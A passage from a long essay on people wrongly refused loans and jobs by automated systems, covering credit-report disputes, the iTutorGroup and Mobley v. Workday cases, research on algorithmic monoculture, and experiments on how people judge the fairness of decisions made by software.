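A welfare agency that admits a mistake usually owes the claimant a calculable sum. But banks and employers don't owe anyone a loan or a job, so people whom software wrongly refuses have nothing to collect, and many never learn that the refusal was wrong. Credit refusals are easier to correct than hiring refusals because American law gives borrowers a procedure for it.

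### A debt that belonged to somebody else

Denise Carter and the sums and dates in her case are invented, but the time limits come from the US Fair Credit Reporting Act. She lives in Ohio, has agreed to buy a house, and applies for a $300,000 mortgage on Monday 2 March 2026. A credit reporting agency, which keeps files on borrowers, has put another woman's unpaid $1,800 card bill in her file because their names are nearly the same. The bill lowers her credit score, and on 6 March the lender's software rejects her application.

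The lender has to tell the applicant which agency's report it relied on and what her score was. She can get a free copy of the file if she asks within 60 days, and she can dispute anything in it. She reads the file on 12 March and writes to the agency the same day.

The agency now has 30 days to investigate, or up to 45 if she sends more evidence in the meantime. Within five business days it must pass the dispute to the debt collector that reported the bill, and the collector checks its own records. If the collector can't confirm that the bill is Denise's, the agency must delete it. The agency then has five business days to tell her the result, so she might not hear until 17 April.

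The collector's check is the weak step. If the collector's records contain the same mix-up, it will confirm the bill in good faith, as the council officer confirmed the Hales' refusal by reading the same wrong total. Denise could then sue or add a short statement to her file, though scoring software normally ignores such statements.

If the check goes well and the agency deletes the bill on time, the correction takes about five weeks, whereas the Hales waited a year. If Denise asks, the agency must also notify any lender that received the old version in the past six months. But the Act doesn't require the lender to reconsider her application, and her contract for the house gave her only until 3 April to find a loan.

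So in late March she has to give up the house or accept another lender's offer at 7.5%. With a clean file she would have paid 6.5%. On a $300,000 loan over 30 years, the higher rate raises the monthly payment from $1,896.20 to $2,097.64, an extra $201.44 a month or about $72,500 in total.

She can replace the loan once her file is clean. If she does so after a year, she will have paid about $22,400 in interest instead of $19,400, and the new loan might cost her $6,000 in fees, so the stranger's bill will have cost her about $9,000. This assumes that interest rates haven't moved. If borrowers with clean files are paying 7.5% by then, a new loan saves her nothing, and she may go on paying the extra $201 a month for decades. The corrected file gets her the right rate for the day she reapplies, which may be higher than the rate she should have had in March.

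A payment of $9,000 would probably make up for the milder version, but it isn't obvious who should pay. The lender relied on the report in good faith, and the agency owes damages only if it was at least careless. If no lender had seen the false entry, *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) would probably have kept her claim for damages out of federal court. If she had turned down the expensive loan, the seller would have sold the house to somebody else, and the agency's letter in April would not have helped her get it back.

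The best measurement of how often credit reports contain errors still dates from 2012, when the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection agency, reported on 1,001 people who had reviewed their credit reports with expert help. About 26% found at least one error that might matter to a lender, and 21% got a report changed by disputing it. The score changed for 13%, and 5% moved into a band where lenders typically charge less. Another federal agency, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, received more than two million complaints about credit reporting in 2024, but these are weak evidence of how many files are wrong because credit repair firms submit some of them in bulk.

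### The tutors who were too old

iTutorGroup hired people in the United States to teach English online to students in China. According to the EEOC (2023), the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law, the company programmed its application software to reject women aged 55 or older and men aged 60 or older, and it turned away more than 200 qualified people. One of them applied with her real date of birth and was rejected at once, HR Dive reports. About a day later she sent in the same application with a more recent date of birth, and the company offered her an interview.

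The company denied the allegations but settled for $365,000, less than $1,825 for each rejected applicant. It had already stopped hiring in the United States, but it agreed to interview those applicants if it resumed.

It is hard to say what would have compensated them fully. Suppose one of them would have competed with nineteen equally good people for a post that would have earned her $15,000 before she found other work. Her lost chance was worth $750 on average, but the pay she actually lost was either $15,000 or nothing, depending on whether she would have got the post. Nobody can find out which, because the competition never took place.

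Reconsidering a wrongly rejected applicant can do more for her than money if the employer hires all the time. A call centre that takes on thirty people a month can put her into the next round, which gives her the consideration she should have had before and is close to what Gardner means by the next best way of keeping a broken promise. But if somebody else now holds the only post, the most the employer can do is read her application properly and tell her what the decision would have been. Some people would want that, although consideration is worth less when it can't lead to the job.

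### Mobley v. Workday

The tutor could expose the rule because she suspected her age was the reason and needed to change only one field. Most applicants have less information. *Digital Decisions, Tangible Consequences*, by Rana (2026), points out that a rejected applicant often doesn't know whether anyone read the application, and that the evidence stays with the organisation that designed or bought the software.

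Derek Mobley lost his IT job in 2017. He sent more than 150 applications through Workday, which employers use for recruitment, and heard nothing for nine months, according to Manasturean's *Help Wanted, Screened by Algorithms*. Then he got an email at 1:30 on a weekend morning about a post he had applied for that week. He concluded from this that a machine had sent it, but he could not tell from the email what the software had done with his applications.

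In 2023 Mobley sued Workday itself, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability. The court found it plausible that Workday was an "agent" of the employers, because they might have handed it their usual job of rejecting and advancing candidates (Akin Gump, *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed*, 2026). In May 2025 it let applicants aged 40 or over pursue the age claim together (Bloomberg Government, *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, 2025). More than 15,000 people have joined. In July 2026 the court refused Workday an early appeal on whether applicants can use federal age law to challenge a practice because of its effects, according to Law360's case page, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

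On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the judge, Rita Lin, to break up that group and to reject wider classes based on race, sex, age and disability. Its main argument about the 15,000 is that "there is no evidence" its AI features ever scored the overwhelming majority of them (Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026)). The company also argues that employers decide which features to switch on and whom to reject. The hearing is on 9 March 2027.

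More than three years into the best-known lawsuit about automated rejection, the two sides are still arguing over whether software assessed the applicants. Workday also points out that the applicants describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence that the features made no difference, because it doesn't show who was rejected or how often, but it is better evidence that applicants can't tell from a rejection whether software caused it.

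If the applicants win, they will probably get money and perhaps changes to the software. The proposed classes cover applications over six years, so employers will have filled nearly all of the jobs by then.

### When the next employer uses the same software

Employers rarely reverse a rejection, so applicants who are wrongly rejected usually have to apply elsewhere. This works well as long as the next employer does not make the same mistake.

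In 2022 Deborah Hellman and the philosopher Kathleen Creel argued that an arbitrary hiring rule becomes a moral problem when most employers use it. They don't think a single employer who interviews only people with purple shoelaces wrongs the people he turns away. His rule serves his own interests badly, but he doesn't owe it to applicants to pursue those interests well. (Rejecting people for their race is wrong for other reasons.) If most employers buy software that contains the shoelace rule, however, it shuts some people out of a large part of working life. Harm on that scale needs a justification, which a pointless rule can't provide and even an accurate one might not.

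Cen and Raghavan's right to be an exception can apply to a single decision, but in practice it differs from this view less than it appears to. The care they ask for depends on the harm, and one rejection usually does little harm to someone who has other employers to try.

Suppose a group of people who all deserve an interview apply to the same ten employers, and each employer wrongly rejects 10% of them. If the employers' errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject a given person is 0.1^10, or one in ten billion. If they all use one model that always gives the same answer about the same person, the chance is one in ten.

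| Employers that wrongly reject a person | People affected, independent errors | People affected, one shared model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 349 | 900 |
| One | 387 | 0 |
| Two | 194 | 0 |
| Three to nine | 70 | 0 |
| All ten | 0 | 100 |

Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 10% of the same 1,000 qualified applicants. They make 1,000 wrong rejections in total, whether they use separate models that err on different people or one shared model that rejects the same 100 people every time. An inspector who checked any one employer would find an error rate of 10% and couldn't tell which arrangement it belonged to. Most applicants do better under the shared model, because it never wrongly rejects them. But the other 100 have nowhere left to apply, and a person rejected by ten employers will probably conclude that the fault is hers.

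Real systems fall somewhere in between. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) measures the overlap by dividing the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected by chance. For two employers with the shared model above, this is 10% divided by 1%, or 10. The researchers also trained sets of models on credit and census data. Sets trained on the same records generally failed the same individuals more often than sets trained on separate records, though their error rates were almost identical. Building on the same large pretrained model had mixed effects. In one test, which predicted whether celebrities in photographs were wearing earrings or necklaces, the failures of models built from scratch overlapped the most, the opposite of what the researchers expected.

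Better evidence comes from real applicants. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) used records from pymetrics, a company that screened applicants for 156 employers by having them play online games. The records cover about 3.4 million people between 2018 and 2022. For each post, pymetrics trained a model on the games of at least 50 current employees, and it recommended against 41.8% of applications. Of the people who applied for ten posts, 4% were recommended against every time. If each post had independently had a 41.8% chance of recommending against them, the figure would have been about one person in 6,000. This comparison is rough because some posts were harder to get than others, but the researchers' more careful test also found far more repeated rejection than chance would produce.

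The company stored each person's results and reused them for any application within 330 days, so someone who played badly because she had flu could still be judged on those results months later.

The study doesn't show how many of the repeated rejections were mistakes. Some people may have suited none of the jobs they applied for. Bommasani and colleagues compared their results with an earlier experiment, in which researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies and the rate of repeated rejection matched chance. But those applications were written to be equally appealing, so there were no weak candidates for every company to turn down. The gap between the two studies therefore probably overstates the effect of sharing a vendor.

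When pymetrics ran 939 of the applicants through 495 of its models, every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 of them. But a person would have had to apply for about 25 posts to bring the risk of being rejected for all of them below one in a thousand, compared with 10 if the models' decisions had been independent. A recommendation also only put an applicant in the pile that a recruiter might read.

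### The same number of jobs

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, think the worry about exclusion is mistaken, mainly because software doesn't change how many jobs there are. If three people apply for two jobs, one of them ends up without a job whether or not the employers share a ranking. If the rankings are random, each person has a one in three chance of being left out under both arrangements. An employer who uses the shared ranking and loses the top candidate to a rival hires the next person on the list.

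This is a strong objection to the simple version of the argument about hiring, since the hundred people in the example above who got no interviews presumably left room for a hundred others. But the objection depends on the number of places being fixed, and Hedden and Raghavan accept that a shared algorithm would leave more people with nothing if each firm took everyone above a set score. Lending is much closer to that case. A bank that refuses Denise doesn't have to lend the money to the next person on a list, so when ten banks rely on the same wrong file, there may be one fewer homeowner.

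Even in hiring, it matters whether the same people keep losing. Two years out of work is usually much more than twice as bad as one, because savings run out and some people stop looking. Hedden and Raghavan reply that any decent algorithm changes its rankings as people gain experience, and that separate algorithms can also leave the same person jobless year after year. That is possible, but rankings are less likely to change quickly when a company reuses old test results for eleven months.

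Employers that share an algorithm may also hire weaker candidates overall. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows mathematically that this can happen even if the shared algorithm is more accurate than anything the firms would use separately, because independent judgments bring in more information. Each firm can still do better for itself by using the shared algorithm, so none has a reason to stop. Creel and Hellman suggest keeping several models of about equal accuracy and choosing one at random for each decision. An employer would lose little by doing this, and a wrongly rejected applicant would have a chance of a different answer next time.

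### Recruiters already do this

Defenders of automated screening can fairly say that recruiters have always thrown away good applications without a word, and that loan officers turned down good borrowers long before software did. It is also unrealistic to compare automated screening with careful human reading. The average post in the pymetrics data drew 2,404 applications. At three minutes each, one recruiter would need three weeks of full-time work to read them, and many employers would have looked at only the first few dozen.

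Silent rejections and lost jobs predate automation, but automation can make biased decisions more uniform. In the experiment with invented applications, companies called back roughly a quarter of applicants, and the rate for black applicants was 2.1 percentage points lower than for white ones. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) notes that this gap varied widely between employers. About a fifth of the companies accounted for nearly half of the bias, so a black applicant whom one company turned away often had a fairer one to try. If the companies had all bought the same biased software, she would have had no fairer company to try.

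Software also has an advantage over recruiters, because the same application should get the same answer twice. The tutor found iTutorGroup's rule in about a day by changing her date of birth. A recruiter with the same prejudice could have called the second application stronger, and she would have had trouble proving otherwise. Complete records also reveal patterns that no single rejection can. Overall, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of black applicants and 58.3% of white ones, which is within the limit American regulators use to look for discrimination. When Bommasani and colleagues checked each job separately, about one in ten failed the same test for black applicants.

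However, only people who have the right records can use that advantage. Workday says the data that the plaintiffs in *Mobley* obtained through the court don't include the applicants' ages.

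## How people judge decisions made by machines

Derek Mobley had to guess whether a person or a program had turned him down. In an experiment, psychologists can give two groups the same refusal and tell one that a manager decided and the other that a computer did. They can also let only some people argue their case. These experiments measure how fairly people think they were treated, not whether they were wronged. But they can test the instrumental view of hearings, which holds that people want a hearing only because it might change the result. If that is right, people should lose interest in a hearing that can't change it.

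### Speaking beforehand, too late, or never

*Young children are more willing to accept group decisions* (Grocke, Rossano and Tomasello, 2018) describes an early experiment, published by the psychologist Robert Folger in 1977, on how having a say affects people's judgments of a decision. Ten-year-old boys worked for a reward, and a "manager" of their own age then divided it. Some boys could tell the manager how they wanted it divided, and the others could not. When the manager kept more than he gave, the boys who had spoken were more satisfied with their share than those who could not. They also rated the procedure as fairer, even when the split was equal.

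The boys in Folger's study may have liked speaking because they thought it gave them some control over the manager. John Thibaut and Laurens Walker proposed in 1975 that people want a say for that reason. Tom Tyler and Allan Lind later argued that people also see being allowed to speak as a sign that the group values them. The boys' ratings fit both explanations, because a manager who hears a preference might act on it.

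In 1990, Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley tested whether people value having a say only because it might change the outcome. An experimenter gave undergraduates a scheduling task and a target for how much to get done. Some students gave their views before the experimenter set the target, others gave them after hearing the target and knowing it would not change, and the rest had no say. Students who spoke beforehand thought the procedure fairest, followed by those who spoke afterward, then those who never spoke. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, cite the result as support for the view that people can value a procedure regardless of its effect on outcomes.

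The students who gave their opinions only after the decision was made are the closest laboratory equivalent to people who get a hearing after a refusal. Their ratings suggest that a late hearing does some good even if it changes nothing, though less than an early one. They also count against the idea that a hearing matters only if the listener might still change their mind, at least as a description of how people feel. However, some students may have been rating the experimenter's politeness in asking.

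The comparison with a real appeal is loose. An appeal can change the outcome, as the Hales' did, so it should help more than speaking too late did. But the students had lost nothing while they waited to speak. The late speakers never got a different target, so the result does not show whether reversing the decision would have closed the gap between them and the students who spoke first.

Asking people for their views and then overruling them can backfire. Grocke and colleagues had 160 children aged three and five play a game with a toy pig and a toy cow. The group had to choose between a box that gave everyone two stickers and a box that gave one puppet three and the child only one. The puppets always chose the unfair box. Depending on the version, they ignored the child, asked which box she wanted and then overruled her, gave an excuse (it was the pig's birthday), or asked her to agree.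 Children of both ages protested less when the puppets had asked them to agree. The three-year-olds tolerated being ignored better than the five-year-olds did, but they protested more when the puppets asked for their opinion and then went against it. Perhaps they hadn't expected a say until somebody offered one. The experiment was small, with 20 children of each age in each version, and only stickers were at stake, but a council that invites comments on a refusal and then sends the same letter again risks the same reaction.

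People may value the chance to speak even if they don't use it. *Action or opportunity* describes a laboratory experiment with 100 undergraduates in which having the opportunity to speak predicted how fair people thought the procedure was, but actually speaking did not. The phone calls made by the Hales' council were worth their cost only if being heard was worth more than £9 to each of the 200 claimants with something relevant to say. If all 1,000 claimants value the chance itself, it would need to be worth only £1.80 to each of them.

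### The same decision from a person and from a program

In a 2018 study by Min Kyung Lee, people read about decisions at work that were described identically, except that some were said to be made by a manager and others by an algorithm. Readers found the manager and the algorithm about equally fair when the decision was about assigning tasks or setting shifts. They found the algorithm less fair when it was about hiring somebody or rating their work, which they thought took human skill.

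In four laboratory experiments and a larger one inside an organisation, Newman, Fast and Harmon (2020) found that people judged personnel decisions less fair when an algorithm made them, because they assumed that it had left out whatever can't be put into numbers. They assumed this even when the algorithm's decision was identical to a person's. Lavanchy and colleagues (2023) put people in the place of job applicants and found that they rated fully automated hiring as less fair than hiring with a human involved, whether the result went for or against them. Chun and colleagues (2024) found that people miss respectful treatment and attention to them as individuals when an algorithm evaluates them.

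These objections resemble the philosophers' narrower duty, which requires an organisation to check whether its rule fits the person. But people don't object to software in every setting. In *Grading by AI makes me feel fairer?*, college students thought grading by an AI system was fairer than grading by their teachers, mostly because they considered an algorithm more transparent. A student who suspects that her teacher has favourites may prefer a program that ignores who she is.

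Most of these people were imagining a decision, but *Perceived algorithmic evaluation and job satisfaction among older employees* surveyed older people about their actual jobs. Those who felt that algorithms evaluated them tended to be less satisfied with their work. This link was explained mainly by a feeling that their employer treated them as less than human, and less by their workload. The finding is an association, and unhappy employees may notice the software more.

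Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, tested whether a better explanation helps. In three experiments, they gave people invented cases about a refused loan, a promotion, car insurance priced by a sensor in the car, an airline choosing whom to bump off an overbooked flight, and a bank freezing an account over suspected money laundering. Every case ended badly for the person concerned, because that is when people are most likely to want an explanation. The explanations came in four styles:

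- a list of the factors that counted for and against the person, with their weights
- how far each fact would have had to differ to change the result
- the past case that most resembled the person's
- figures on how people of the same age, sex or similar category had fared

The style of explanation made a difference mainly when the same participant saw several styles and could compare them. When each participant saw only one, the differences between the cases hid any effect. A real applicant gets one letter, so rewording it would probably make little difference to her. In their comments, participants complained that the decisions were arbitrary, lumped people together and were undignified, though they sometimes counted it in a decision's favour that a machine had made it. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (Rasel, Amlan and colleagues,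 2025) describes a later comparison of five styles. Explanations helped people understand, but whether they thought a decision fair depended more on its outcome than on the style.

In *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Yurrita (2023) argues that explanations should be judged by whether they help people contest decisions, and that researchers had been testing them for the wrong purpose. To meet her standard, explanations must also cover why the organisation built and used the system. The same year, she and five colleagues gave 267 people a loan scenario and varied whether the applicant got an explanation, whether the applicant could contest the decision, and whether a human oversaw the software. Explanations made people feel better informed, and the chance to contest made the procedure seem fairer. Human oversight made no detectable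 difference. Lyons and colleagues (2022) asked people to choose between ways of reviewing an automated decision, and found that borrowers cared more about the kind and speed of review than about who carried it out.

People who like an appeal may value it for the mistakes it catches, as the instrumental view holds, or for the standing it gives them, as the intrinsic view holds. None of these experiments can separate the two views. Nearly all of them kept the software's accuracy the same, so their results would look the same either way. Bansak and Paulson (2024) varied performance in an experiment where about 9,000 people chose between human and algorithmic decision-makers for bail and bank loans. But the participants were judging decisions about other people, and people may weigh accuracy and a hearing differently when the decision is about them.

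The participants in this research also came mostly from a few countries. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Starke, Baleis and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 39 studies with more than 25,000 observations. Researchers ran 23 of the studies in the United States, one in South Korea and one in China. Eleven dealt with criminal justice and seven with work. Most of the 39 studies covered the fairness of outcomes, and fewer covered the fairness of the procedure. Because the research was concentrated in a few countries, Rasel and colleagues have since surveyed students in Bangladesh. Their survey included ride-sharing apps and beauty filters, which are very different from a decision to refuse someone a benefit.

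### Eight choices between hiring systems

For their experiment, Wang and colleagues recruited 1,919 Americans who were looking for work, three-quarters of whom said that an AI system had evaluated them before. Each person saw eight pairs of hiring systems, picked the one they would rather face from each pair, and rated how acceptable each system was.

Each system had six features. One was who decides, which could be the AI alone, a human choosing among the applicants the AI had let through, or a human who gets the AI's suggestions. Another was the error rate, the share of qualified applicants the system wrongly rejects, which was 10%, 20% or 30%. The other four were either present or absent: a meaningful explanation, an option to ask for a human from the start (the opt-out), a fresh look by a human after a rejection (the appeal), and an independent audit for bias. A computer chose each feature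 at random, so an appeal was as likely to appear with a 10% error rate as with a 30% one.

According to the error-correction account, which applies the instrumental view to software, applicants value an appeal for the mistakes it undoes. A system that wrongly rejects 30% of qualified people makes three times as many of these mistakes as one that wrongly rejects 10%, so if this account is right, people should care more about an appeal as the error rate rises. According to the performance-independent account, applicants value procedures partly for what they express about a person's standing, so an appeal should matter about as much to them at a 10% error rate as at 30%.

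Failing to find a rise would not have been enough to support the performance-independent account, because a small or noisy experiment can miss a real rise. Wang and colleagues therefore decided beforehand to call a change negligible only if its whole 90% confidence interval lay between −0.05 and 0.05, on a scale where 1 means people are certain to choose the system.

| Feature | Effect on the probability of choosing a system | Change in that effect as the error rate rises from 10% to 30% | Inside the ±0.05 bound? |
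|---|---|---|---|
| A human involved in the decision | +0.272 | −0.046 | No |
| Appeal | +0.156 | +0.001 | Yes |
| Opt-out | +0.129 | +0.005 | Yes |
| Explanation | +0.128 | +0.010 | Yes |
| Independent bias audit | +0.068 | +0.012 | Yes |
| Error rate cut from 30% to 10% | +0.285 | | |

Systems with an appeal won about 58% of their pairings and systems without one won about 42%, which is the appeal's effect of 0.156. The effects can be roughly added up. In one of the pairs, system A left the decision to the AI, wrongly rejected 10% of qualified applicants and gave no explanation. System B had a human decide after seeing the AI's suggestions and explained its decisions, but it wrongly rejected 30%. The two systems were otherwise the same. B gains 0.287 for this particular arrangement of human and AI, gains 0.128 for the explanation and loses 0.285 for the errors, which leaves it ahead by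 0.13. So about 63% of people would pick B, although it wrongly rejects three times as many qualified applicants.

The value of the appeal did not rise with the error rate. The confidence interval ran from −0.020 to 0.022, well inside the bound. The opt-out and the audit also passed, but they are weaker tests. The audit checks for bias between groups, which has little to do with the overall error rate, and nobody had told the participants how accurate the human decision-maker would be if they opted out.

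Human involvement was the exception. Its value was nearly the same at the two lower error rates (0.285 and 0.289) but dropped to 0.239 at the highest. The confidence interval for the change went as low as −0.067, beyond the bound, so Wang and colleagues could not conclude that the value was steady. They don't conclude that it fell either, since the change was no longer significant under another standard statistical model. In any case, the change was in the opposite direction from the one expected on the error-correction account, where a human should be worth more as the software gets worse. One possible reason is that the error rate described the whole system. If a system that includes a human still turns away 30% of the qualified applicants, the human can't be helping much.

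Another comparison counts against error correction as the explanation for people's preferences. Participants slightly preferred a human who gets suggestions from the AI to one who sees only the applicants the AI has passed. This preference did not grow as the AI got worse. It should have grown if error correction explained it, because only the human who gets suggestions can accept someone the AI would have rejected.

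### How much of an appeal's value is correction

The same figures allow a rough estimate of how much error correction could explain. Each percentage point off the error rate was worth about 0.014. Suppose applicants want an appeal only for the mistakes it undoes, and expect it to undo half of them. At an error rate of 10%, an appeal would correct mistakes for 5 in every 100 qualified applicants and should be worth about 0.07. At 30%, it would do so for 15 and should be worth about 0.21. The value of an appeal should therefore rise by 0.14 between the two error rates, but it rose by 0.001.

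The rise would be smaller if applicants expected appeals to correct few mistakes, but for it to stay within the confidence interval, they would have to expect an appeal to undo no more than about 8% of them. At an error rate of 20%, such an appeal would be worth only about 0.02 to them, and the actual value was 0.156. On these assumptions, error correction explains at most about a seventh of the appeal's value.

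However, these assumptions may not hold. Wang and colleagues point out that applicants may trust appeals less as errors increase, because a firm that wrongly rejects 30% of good candidates may not handle appeals carefully either. If applicants think appeals correct about the same number of wrongful rejections whatever the error rate, they would value appeals the same at every error rate, even if they cared only about having those rejections corrected. Applicants might also take the offer of an appeal as a sign that the system is better than its stated error rate.

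A more selfish motive would produce the same pattern. An applicant who was rightly rejected also benefits from a second look, because the next person might make a mistake in her favour. Few people know whether an employer would consider them qualified, and the chance that a reviewer mistakenly accepts an unqualified applicant doesn't depend on how many qualified people the software wrongly rejects. Someone with this motive cares only about the outcome, but would make the same choices as someone who values the procedure for its own sake.

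Participants may also have treated the six rows as a checklist. A participant who gives each system a point for every attractive feature and picks the higher total will value the appeal equally at every error rate, even with no view about dignity. The flat results for all four procedural features fit this explanation as well as the performance-independent account. Participants were at least paying attention to the error rate, since 92% correctly recalled that it had varied.

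So the experiment is strong evidence against a simple error-correction account and weaker evidence that people value a hearing in itself. Other research gives the latter some support. As Wang and colleagues note, people are much more willing to use an imperfect forecasting algorithm if they may adjust its forecasts, even when the adjustments allowed are too small to improve them much. Nussberger and colleagues (2022) found that people want to be able to understand an AI system's decisions however accurate it is, but consider this less important as accuracy rises.

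The experiment did not test the hardest case for the intrinsic view, a system that never makes a mistake. The error rate never fell below 10%, which is high enough to make an appeal worth having on any view. The choices were also hypothetical, and participants didn't have to fill in a form or wait 37 weeks for an appeal. They couldn't turn down both systems, and they learned only that an appeal was available, not whether it worked. People who sign up for paid online surveys may also differ from other job seekers.

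The large effect of human involvement also seems to conflict with Yurrita's loan experiment, where human oversight had no effect. Wang and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the human only supervised the software in the loan scenario but made the decision in theirs. People may care a lot about whether a human makes the decision but very little about whether one supervises it. This preference is for a human in general, and it is not evidence of whether the human would decide any better.

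### After a reversal

Researchers do not seem to have published an experiment, up to late 2026, in which people were wrongly refused something, had the refusal reversed, and were then asked what they still held against the organisation. They have varied who decides, who gets to speak and how often the system errs. Wang and colleagues offered an appeal as a feature of a system, but nobody in their experiment lost a job, appealed and won.

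An older review, Brockner and Wiesenfeld's *An integrative framework* (1996), covered 45 samples of people and found that the fairness of a procedure matters most to those who get a bad outcome. A reversal turns a bad outcome into a good one, so on this evidence it should make people mind an unfair procedure less. But the review also found that people's satisfaction with a result depends more on the result itself, while their opinion of the institution depends more on how it decided. Margaret Hale would then be content with her £6,240 but still think badly of the council.

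Lavanchy's study supports the same conclusion, since applicants rated automated hiring as less fair even when it favoured them. But getting a job from software at the first attempt is different from getting it after the software has wrongly rejected you. The Dutch families who spoke to the Hamer commission had been through both the wrong decision and its reversal, and many still had complaints that money couldn't settle. They had also lost years, and interviews can't show how much of their complaint would remain without that loss.

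Researchers could run something close to the instant-reversal test in a laboratory. Suppose 400 people do half an hour's work for pay, and software decides who gets a £5 bonus that all of them have earned. A quarter get it straight away. The software refuses another quarter, then corrects itself five minutes later without comment. It also refuses the other half, but they can write to a person. Half of these people get the bonus with a reply that addresses what they wrote, and the rest get it with a reply that shows nobody read it. Everyone gets the bonus in the end, and nobody loses more than a few minutes.

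If the four groups rate the organiser equally, people either feel no residual injury at this scale or get over it quickly. If those whom the software silently corrected rate the organiser lower than those who got the bonus at once, some of the injury outlasts the reversal. If a reply that answers the complaint closes that gap and an empty reply doesn't, what people lacked was consideration of their complaint. Repeating the experiment with a manager in place of the software would show whether it matters that a machine made the decision. The bonuses would cost £2,000. Results for a £5 bonus may not hold for larger losses, such as a year's rent, which an experimenter could not ethically impose.

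### Whether feeling wronged is evidence of a wrong

Experiments on how people judge automated decisions measure feelings, and *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2025) gives a good reason to be careful about relying on them. Its two experiments asked 1,193 people about algorithms that recommend whom to interview for a job or release on bail. Nearly everybody approved of an algorithm that ignored people's demographic group and condemned one that favoured historically privileged groups. They disagreed about one that favoured groups with a history of discrimination against them. In hiring, liberals rated it as highly as the neutral algorithm, and conservatives rated it as badly as the one that favoured the privileged. On bail, racial minorities and the majority disagreed about it. Whether or not that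 algorithm is fair, about half of these people are wrong about it, and the strength of their feelings doesn't show which half.

People can also be mistaken about the facts. *Bridging Formal and Perceived Fairness* (Lindermayr, Cerrato and colleagues, 2026) suggests that people judge a system by their own picture of how it works, which is often incomplete or inaccurate. The students who preferred AI grading thought that algorithms were transparent, although many researchers complain that they are opaque. The people in Newman's experiments assumed that the algorithm used less information than a manager who had made the same decision. Sometimes that is true, as it was of the lender that looked only at Ray's postcode. But an employee who resents a rating because she wrongly thinks the software ignored her six months of sick leave has no grievance on that ground.

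Organisations can also make people feel fairly treated without treating them fairly. Binns and colleagues warn that some style of explanation might do this by playing on people's biases. People may also stay quiet when they have been treated unfairly. The three-year-olds whom the puppets ignored made less fuss than the five-year-olds, but that doesn't show that they were treated fairly. An applicant who has had a hundred applications go unanswered may expect as little as the three-year-olds did, and so may not complain.

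Wang's participants preferred systems with an appeal, which shows that they value an appeal, but not that they think an employer who doesn't offer one has wronged them. Airline passengers would similarly choose a flight with a free meal over one without, and nobody wrongs them by selling the other kind. Participants also rated whether an employer has the right to use AI for hiring at 2.85 out of 5 on average, below the 3.24 they gave their own willingness to apply to such an employer. People put up with treatment they doubt is legitimate, so neither their choices nor their applications show directly what they think others owe them.

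A complaint about procedure reflects more than disappointment with the result if people still make it after a good outcome. The boys in Folger's study rated the mute procedure as less fair even when the split was equal. The applicants in Lavanchy's study called a system unfair after it had favoured them, though they had nothing to gain by saying so.

Feelings are even better evidence if what an action expresses is part of what makes it wrong, as Hellman holds. The meaning of an insult depends on how people in a community use and understand the words. One listener can misunderstand it, but if nearly everyone hears contempt, that is strong evidence of contempt. Similarly, people's reactions could be evidence that a firm shows contempt when it reads some applications and leaves the rest to software, but only if those reactions are widely shared. Lee's readers didn't mind an algorithm that set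 shifts, and the students welcomed one that marked their essays, so there seems to be no general understanding that a decision by software is an insult.

Lindermayr and colleagues argue that organisations should consider people's perceptions alongside technical tests, because a system that passes every test of fairness but strikes people as unjust will lose their trust. That is a good reason for a council to care what claimants think, whether or not they are right. But it does not show that the system is unjust, since an unfounded rumour could damage trust in the same way.

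A feeling of injury is reasonable evidence of a wrong when it lasts after people learn how the decision was made, and when people who gained from the decision share it. Complaints about having no voice meet this standard fairly well. Lind's students knew exactly when they had spoken and what effect it could have, and Folger's boys objected even when they got an equal share. Complaints about being judged by a machine meet it less well, because they depend on the task and often on guesses about what the machine took into account. An organisation can correct those guesses by telling people the truth, provided it did consider the facts they were worried about.

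## What a human decision-maker adds

A person looked at the Hales' case in January 2026, ten months before the tribunal corrected it, but he only read the wrong total off a screen. Anyone who wants people to make these decisions therefore has to say what a person would add by doing the job properly, and whether a later correction would do just as well. The usual answers are that a person can answer for the decision, depart from a rule that doesn't fit, understand what the outcome means to the person affected, and take the blame if it is wrong.

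### What a person might contribute

The philosopher John Tasioulas gives the fullest defence of answerability in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law* (2024), where he considers whether AI could replace appeal judges. A judge commits herself to a ruling as the right way to apply the law, so the loser can ask her to answer for it. Tasioulas thinks people have reason to value this answerability even when they believe the ruling is wrong. The people who design and install an AI judge are also answerable to everybody it affects, but for the system as a whole, and none of them decided that a particular person should lose.

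An organisation can make someone answerable for a decision they didn't make, though. Suppose the Hales' council had put a named officer on the November refusal, with a duty to defend it or withdraw it when the couple phoned. Ministers often answer for decisions they inherited, and she could have done the same. The officer who confirmed the refusal in January had made his own decision and still couldn't have defended it. The Hales lacked somebody with the duty and the information to defend the refusal, and a council can provide that person even if software makes the decision.

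The reasons people give are also less reliable than they look. Cox (2026), in *Hardwiring Hercules?*, argues that a conscientious judge who is unsure what she ought to do will often, and rationally, write an opinion that doesn't match how she decided. Suppose a tenant's claim is in time only on a lenient reading of a deadline, and the judge thinks that reading has a 40% chance of being right. If she wrongly allows the claim, a council loses £300, but if she wrongly refuses it, the tenant loses her home. The judge may sensibly allow it and then write an opinion defending the lenient reading, even though she thinks it is probably wrong.

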